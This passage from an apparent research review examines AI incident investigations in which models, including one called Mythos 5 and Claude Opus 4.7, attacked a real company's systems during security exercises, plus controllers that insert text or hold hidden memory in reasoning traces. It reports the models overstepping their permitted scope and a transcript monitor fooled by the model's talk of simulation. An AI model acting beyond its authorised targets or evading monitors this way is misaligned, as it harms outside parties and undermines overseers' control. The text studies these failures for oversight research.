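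The fuller assessment also used follow-up questions, reruns of edited transcripts and tools for reading activations. The investigators showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but something in the context led it to a different conclusion.

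The investigators then returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, edited the evidence and ran the model again. With clearer signs of a real system, the share of traces in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before, so its stated belief probably did not determine its choice. It abandoned its original route every time only when given an unambiguous notice that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

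Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. In its trace, it correctly described the target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (67% of reruns instead of 69%). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Permission was therefore the important cue for Opus 4.7. This explanation came from reading the trace and was tested by changing one cue at a time.

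Evidence from inside the models was weaker. Mythos 5 referred to the simulation in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of those, the output of a tool that translates activations into sentences described the environment as real. The tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive. The follow-up questions were also flawed because the answers depended on the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when the investigators described the question as private.

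In one experiment, the investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. A model can therefore become much less likely to follow a clear rule in its prompt within a few steps, whereas a server or firewall applies the same rule at every step. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated from the internet.

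These findings come from a handful of transcripts, and language models graded most of the reruns. The reruns also began partway through each incident, so the models may have been continuing behaviour already in the transcript. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### What does a controller do to the trace?

A separate controller can add text that the reasoner didn't write. On the handshake problem, MetaCtrl added a statement that the reasoning was sufficient before any answer had appeared. Unless the log shows which component wrote each sentence, a reader will mistake the controller's text for the reasoner's own judgement.

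Inserted text can also change what the system does. The closest evidence comes from another of Anthropic's incidents, in which an unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When the investigators reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. They then wrote the opening of its next piece of reasoning themselves. The model stopped every time when they wrote that the situation was real, never when they wrote that the internet was simulated, and 14% of the time when the opening was neutral. In each case, the action depended on the text, so the trace would pass many tests of faithfulness even though the investigators had supplied the reason.

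Other controllers record no reason for their choices. When Bahloul and Malberg's network chooses to decompose a question, the reasoner receives only an instruction to write sub-questions, so any explanation it later gives for the decomposition is a guess. A controller that changes activations may be worse, because the reasoner may then justify a choice that the controller made. Qwen3-4B did this when steering led it to answer a request for a song by setting the volume to 100.

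Whether moving a decision out of the trace improves oversight depends on what makes the decision instead. Schabert and Peters' server takes each step from a procedure that people wrote and can inspect before the run, which is better evidence than a reason the model writes during the run. When a network makes the decision from a sentence embedding, overseers lose the model's imperfect written reason and get no other in its place.

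A controller with its own memory would also weaken Korbak and colleagues' argument for monitoring traces. It could carry information between steps as a list of numbers, so a long plan would no longer have to be written in words. Designers could limit this by giving the controller only a short list of named facts and logging them at every step. The controller might perform worse, but an investigator would know all the information it had.

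Anthropic's tests of its monitors show why records other than the trace are useful. A monitor that reviews transcripts after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. When the investigators removed the trace and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the research model's case, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had identified the harm in its trace. Running the monitor both with and without the trace, and responding to either alarm, would probably have caught both incidents, but it would also raise more false alarms.
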